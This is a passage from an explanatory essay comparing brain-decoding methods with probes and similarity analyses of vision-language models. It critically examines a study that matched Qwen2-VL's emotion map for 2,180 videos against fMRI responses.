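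Decodable information can also go unused in a brain. Robinson and colleagues describe an experiment by Moshel and colleagues in which electrical brain recordings distinguished real faces from realistic computer-generated ones about 170 milliseconds after they appeared, but the participants could not tell which faces were real. This resembles the gap in the excavator study between InternVL's answers and the results of the probe on its activations.

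Kriegeskorte and Douglas reserve the word "representation" for information that other parts of the brain read and that ultimately affects behaviour. Identifying a stimulus with a decoder can't establish this, because the decoder infers the stimulus from brain activity, whereas the brain uses that activity to produce an action. Some researchers therefore check whether the decoder's readout also predicts behaviour. In a case cited by Robinson and colleagues, a decoder could distinguish living from non-living things throughout the visual pathway for objects, but its readout correlated with how quickly people responded only in the higher areas.

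Researchers can easily run the same check on a network by correlating a threat probe's readout with the model's answer score, separately for threatening and safe scenes. A strong correlation would make it more plausible that the model uses the information the probe reads, but the readout and the score could still both depend on some other property of the scene. Researchers would need an intervention to distinguish these possibilities, and neither of the fMRI studies of threat and fear included one.

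### Comparing a model's map of emotions with the brain's

Another approach tests whether a model and a brain group the same material in similar ways. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) used 2,180 short videos chosen to evoke emotion. They compared the answers of Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with brain recordings from five people. On each of 7.1 million trials, the model saw three videos and chose the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two.

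The researchers then gave each video 30 coordinates that would predict these choices. For videos i, j and k with coordinate vectors x, the probability that i and j are the similar pair is

P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Videos that the model repeatedly treats as similar therefore get similar coordinates. These coordinates map the model's answers, not its activations, so they cannot show at which layer, if any, the emotional information becomes readable.

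The researchers compared this map with the brain using representational similarity analysis. For each small brain region, they calculated how similar the responses to every pair of videos were, then did the same for the map's coordinates and correlated the two rankings. The correlation is higher when both place a car crash closer to a knife attack than to a kitten. They also made maps from people's emotion ratings of the videos and from the choices of Llama 3.1, a language-only model given captions.

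Qwen's map matched the brain responses better than the other maps. Its advantage was clearest in areas including high-level visual cortex, a motion-sensitive area and the temporoparietal junction, which earlier work links to social understanding. Du and colleagues conclude that the model captures the brain's organisation of emotion more faithfully than human self-reports do.

The human comparison is weaker than this suggests because no person made the odd-one-out choices. Du and colleagues simulated them from ratings on 34 emotions or 14 broader scales such as pleasantness, so the resulting maps could contain only what those scales measured. The ratings came from online volunteers, not from the five people in the scanner. The researchers prompted Qwen to describe each video's content before choosing, so its choices could also reflect animals, faces, movement and scenery. Brain responses to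 videos reflect all of these, especially in visual and motion areas. Qwen's map may have matched brain responses better because it kept more of the visual content, even if its account of emotion was no better.

Another result in the paper fits this explanation. The researchers used each map to sort the videos into 27 emotion categories. The correct category was among the top three for 98.6% of videos with the map from people's emotion ratings, 72.4% with Llama's and 70.1% with Qwen's. Qwen's map matched the brain best but was the worst of these three at separating emotions.

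Du and colleagues interpret Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence that a model needs visual experience to organise emotions as the brain does. But the two models differ in size, design and training data, and one received videos while the other received captions. A fairer test would compare the same vision-language model on the videos and on the captions.

Similarity of this kind can show that a model's answers and a brain's responses share some structure, which helps researchers choose between candidate descriptions of the brain, but it cannot show that the two systems compute emotion in the same way. Rotating every vector in a map leaves the similarities unchanged, so two systems can match perfectly even if no unit in one responds like any unit in the other. A match also doesn't show that the model feels anything, because a model that had only learned which videos people describe in similar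 terms could produce the same map.

All four maps contained a group of dimensions for intense negative emotion that responded to scenes such as car crashes. To test whether such a dimension corresponds to something in the brain, Du and colleagues suggest editing videos so that only one dimension changes, then showing both versions to people in a scanner. But their existing edits would not isolate threat. When they raised a fear dimension in a video of a peaceful campfire, the edited version showed a vehicle leaping through flames, so the objects and movement changed too. Pairs like those in the excavator study, which show the same objects in a safe and a dangerous arrangement, would be a better starting point.
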